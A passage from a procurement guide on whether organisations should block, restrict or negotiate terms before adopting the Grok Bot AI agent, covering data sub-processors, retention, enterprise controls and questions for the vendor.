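The three names are more useful than the totals. Legora's customers are lawyers, who would presumably ask hard questions about confidentiality. But SpaceXAI has not said which data Legora's Bots can read or whether Legora negotiated special terms. A reviewer can ask Cursor for a call with a customer that handles similar material.

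The most detailed accounts of Grok Bot at work come from its maker. SpaceXSI (2026) reports that its support team handled a 175% increase in tickets without hiring anyone, and that some tickets cost as little as $0.20 to $0.30 to resolve, compared with $1 to $4 for traditional AI support tools. *Building an accounting team with Grok Bot* (Bains, Smerdon and Jenks, 2026) describes five Team Bots that do the company's accounting jobs, from setting up customer accounts to collecting payments.

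These accounts are reasonable evidence that Grok Bot can do useful work, though the company chose which results to publish. They are poor evidence that it is safe for other companies' data, because SpaceXSI runs the service and can presumably see which model handles each request, while its customers cannot.

The support post also gives 14 August as the date Cursor moved into SpaceXSI. 9to5Mac reported the acquisition in June, perhaps because the companies agreed the deal then. A company that assessed Cursor as a supplier before August was assessing an independent business, so it should update its assessment.

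Independent adoption figures for Grok Bot are hard to find, and so are public statements from organisations that have refused or restricted it. This is weak evidence of whether organisations are accepting or rejecting it, since companies rarely announce which software they have banned.

### Four possible decisions

#### Block it

Blocking is the right choice when staff cannot reliably keep prohibited data away from Bots, for example because it arrives by email. Blocking also suits an organisation that cannot accept every provider on Cursor's list and has no way to negotiate.

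The main drawback of blocking Grok Bot is that staff lose a tool that might save them hours of routine work. Some may turn to personal subscriptions, so the company should offer an approved alternative and keep the apps off its devices. On the self-serve Teams plan, device controls and a written policy are the main ways to enforce a block.

#### Allow it for public or low-risk data

A company can let staff use Bots for work that would cause little harm if any listed provider received it, such as researching competitors' public websites, drafting job advertisements and comparing hotel prices. This requires no negotiation and lets the company learn whether the product is useful.

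The rule's weakness is that it depends on people following it. A Bot that starts by comparing hotels becomes much riskier when someone connects it to email to send the booking. Work that needs an employee's main inbox is no longer low risk. The policy should therefore list permitted connectors and logins as well as permitted documents.

#### Allow it on Enterprise, with hooks and a restricted network

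On the Enterprise plan, a company can check prompts with inference hooks, limit the sites its Bots reach and enforce Auto Review. With these controls, it is reasonable to use Grok Bot for ordinary internal documents, provided that the company would accept any listed provider receiving them. The company needs someone to run the security server and test the settings, so this arrangement suits companies with a security team.

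SpaceXSI's own support team offers a sensible model for a pilot. The team first had Grok Bot work through tickets as if responsible for them, but limited it to internal notes and required a person to approve every change. It relaxed those limits as the results became more reliable. A customer could do the same with 50 invoices and compare the Bot's drafts with what its staff would have done.

If a client has forbidden a provider, the company should still keep that client's work out of Grok Bot, because a hook that looks for the client's name would miss any document that does not contain it.

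#### Negotiate written terms on providers first

Negotiating makes sense when the work Grok Bot would be useful for involves personal data or confidential client files. The company would keep Grok Bot away from that data until Anysphere agreed in the order form to fixed providers, advance notice of changes and access to model records.

A large customer is more likely to get these terms than a small one. Even then, Cursor's staff may promise something the software cannot yet do. The customer should ask how the restriction works and see it tested, because suing for breach of contract will not get back data that the wrong provider has already received.

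### Which choice suits which organisation

A small team on the self-serve plan should allow Grok Bot only for public or low-risk data. A design agency with eight staff and no security specialist, for example, can agree on a short list of permitted tasks, but it has few technical controls and probably too little bargaining power to change the contract. If the agency's clients limit who may handle their files, it should keep those files out of Grok Bot, or block Grok Bot if that proves too difficult.

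A European employer that wants Bots to work with staff or customer records should negotiate first, because it has to account for every provider and for data going to the United States. While it negotiates, it can allow Bots to be used for public research. A company that already pays for Microsoft 365 Copilot could test whether Copilot does the same job with Anthropic turned off.

A hospital should block Grok Bot for now. Cursor's published health-privacy agreement does not cover Grok Bot, and a hospital can't ensure that only eligible models handle its requests. Allowing Grok Bot only for the communications team would still be risky, because that team's inbox may contain messages from patients. The hospital could reconsider if Anysphere signed an agreement that closed both gaps.

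A software firm that already uses Cursor Enterprise is the best candidate for hooks and a restricted network. It already has a contract with Anysphere, an account team and, very often, engineers who can run the security server. It should still review Grok Bot as a new product, because an approval for source code in an editor did not cover a Bot that reads sales emails and stores conversations. It could start with internal documents and leave out customers' data.

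That advice changes in two cases. If the firm uses Cursor's model allowlist to keep a client's code away from a particular provider, it needs written terms before that client's team uses Grok Bot. If the firm is on self-serve Teams, it should follow the advice for the small team until it upgrades.

### Questions for the account team

Enterprise customers can ask their Cursor account team these questions. Anything the company relies on should go into the order form. The time limits below are suggestions, and a company with stricter duties to its own clients may need different ones.

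| Question | A sufficient answer |
|---|---|
| Which legal entity is our supplier, and which DPA covers Grok Bot? | The entity's full name and a DPA that expressly includes Grok Bot. |
| Which companies can receive our Grok Bot data? | A dated list with each company's purpose and location. It covers Auto Review, connectors, images and music, and confirms whether Midjourney and Suno are in use. |
| Can you limit our requests to providers we approve? | Yes, in the contract, with a description of how the software enforces it and what happens if an approved provider fails. "By default" is not enough. |
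| How will you tell us about a new provider? | By email to a named address at least 45 days ahead. In an emergency, Anysphere suspends our Bots instead of using the new provider. |
| Can we find out which model served a request? | Yes, through an export or a report within five working days. Anysphere keeps the records for at least 180 days, which would match Microsoft's default. |
| What does each provider keep? | Nothing, except flagged material, with a maximum period for each provider. Models with extra retention stay off for Grok Bot until we approve them separately. |
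| Can anyone train on our data? | No. The promise names SpaceXAI and every outside provider, and still applies if someone changes a privacy setting. |
| What does a prompt contain, and does an inference hook see the destination? | A complete sample request from a test account, showing the history, memory and app data, and whether it names the model. |
| Which models have served our requests since August? | A list by date, or a written statement that the records no longer exist. |
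| Have you fixed the weakness that Profero reported? | The date of the fix and evidence that someone outside the company has tested it. |
| What do you pay if a provider leaks our data? | A limit based on the likely cost of a breach, not on a year's fees. |
| Can we speak to a customer with similar data? | A call with the person who approved Grok Bot there. |

For internal documents, a company needs only four of the twelve answers: who the supplier is, who receives the data, what they keep and whether they train on it. If Cursor can't answer those four questions, the company should allow only public or low-risk data.

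Before using Grok Bot on client files under a contract that restricts sub-processors, the customer also needs a satisfactory answer about approved providers. A clear "no" is still useful because the customer then knows to keep those files out. A promise that the product team is working on the feature should count as a "no" until the feature exists and the customer has tested it.

Extra data retention deserves particular attention because both Copilot products already handle it well. Microsoft keeps Anthropic's preview models that retain data turned off until an administrator enables them, even where other Claude models are on by default. These preview models also come under Anthropic's terms instead of Microsoft's. A Grok Bot customer should ask for a similar separate choice, so that approving Fable for the code editor does not also approve it for Bots.

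### What should reopen the decision

The company should name one person who checks for changes and can suspend Grok Bot. A review every six months would be too slow, because enforcement of the model allowlist went from "not guaranteed" (xAI's wording on 3 September) to nonexistent within about two months.

These events should prompt a new review:

- Cursor adds a company to its sub-processor list or changes what a listed company does. Someone should check the list every two weeks, so that there is still time to object.
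- Cursor or SpaceXAI changes its wording on model choice, the allowlist, usage records or zero retention. Saving a dated copy of each page makes the changes easier to find.
- A new model arrives with different retention terms, or an existing provider changes its terms.
- The company moves to another plan, renews its contract or receives a new version of the DPA.
- A team wants to connect a new kind of data, such as payroll or customer support messages.
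- SpaceXAI, Cursor or a listed provider reports a security incident, or one of the company's monthly tests gives an unexpected result.
- A client adds limits on AI providers to its contract, or a court or regulator changes the rules for sending data abroad.

After some events, the company should stop using Grok Bot for the affected data without waiting for the review to finish. For example, if Cursor lists a provider that a client has forbidden, the client's team should stop using Bots before that provider can receive any requests. A small change to the wording about usage records can normally wait until the next working day.

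A company should also revisit its decision if Grok Bot's controls improve. If Cursor let administrators exclude providers and put model names back into usage records, Grok Bot would match the two Copilot products on the points where it is now weakest. A company that had limited Grok Bot to public data could then consider a wider pilot, starting with a test of whether the new exclusion setting works.
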